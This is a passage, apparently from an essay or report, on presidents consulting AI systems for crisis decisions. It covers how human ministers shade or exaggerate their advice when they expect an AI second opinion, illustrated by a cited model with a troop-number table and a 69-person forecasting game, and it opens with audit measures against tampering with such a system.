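Governments can make this kind of manipulation harder by fixing the instructions before a crisis begins, logging every run, and letting a second ministry put the same file through the same version of the system. If the second ministry gets very different answers, someone should find out why. The staff would have to repeat their measurements whenever the supplier updated the model.

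### Ministers who expect an AI second opinion

Ministers may also change their advice once they know that the president consults an AI system. Krishna and Morgan suggest that hawks may take more extreme positions when they know a leader is also consulting doves. If the system has a known leaning, ministers know which view to counter.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who can predict what an AI system will recommend but doesn't know whether the decision maker will ask it. Suppose the minister wants the president to send 60,000 troops and knows the system would recommend 40,000. The president's initial estimate is also 60,000, and the president gives equal weight to that estimate and to each recommendation.

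| Chance that the president asks the system | Minister recommends | President sends, if the system is not asked | President sends, if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60,000 | 60,000 | – |
| 50% | 66,000 | 63,000 | 55,000 |
| 100% | 80,000 | – | 60,000 |

The minister gets exactly what she wants if she knows whether the president will consult the system. If she has to guess, her recommendation is too high in one case and too low in the other. A president who trusts her judgement should therefore tell her. A president who suspects she wants too large a force has a reason not to tell her.

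In this model, even a minister who wants the president to have the right number will exaggerate if she thinks the system is wrong. The president doesn't realize this and treats her figure as an honest estimate. A president who did could ask her what she expected the system to recommend and what she would have advised without the system.

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting game with 69 people, who received prepared advice labelled as coming from AI systems or a human expert. When participants saw recommendations from two AI systems, they gave their own first estimate about a third of the weight. Shifting one recommendation to offset the other's error made their final forecasts more accurate on average, though not fully accurate. The participants only received advice, so the game doesn't show whether human advisers would make such shifts.

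The same problem arises in Migrow and colleagues' model if the second opinion comes from a machine. The intelligence chief who wanted 11,000 extra troops was honest when the president relied on him alone, but would have a reason to lie once a well-informed AI system gave the president another estimate. Krishna and Morgan point out that a leader would certainly gain from two experts if neither knew about the other. A president could try to get that benefit by consulting the system in secret, but ministers would soon assume that every president does.
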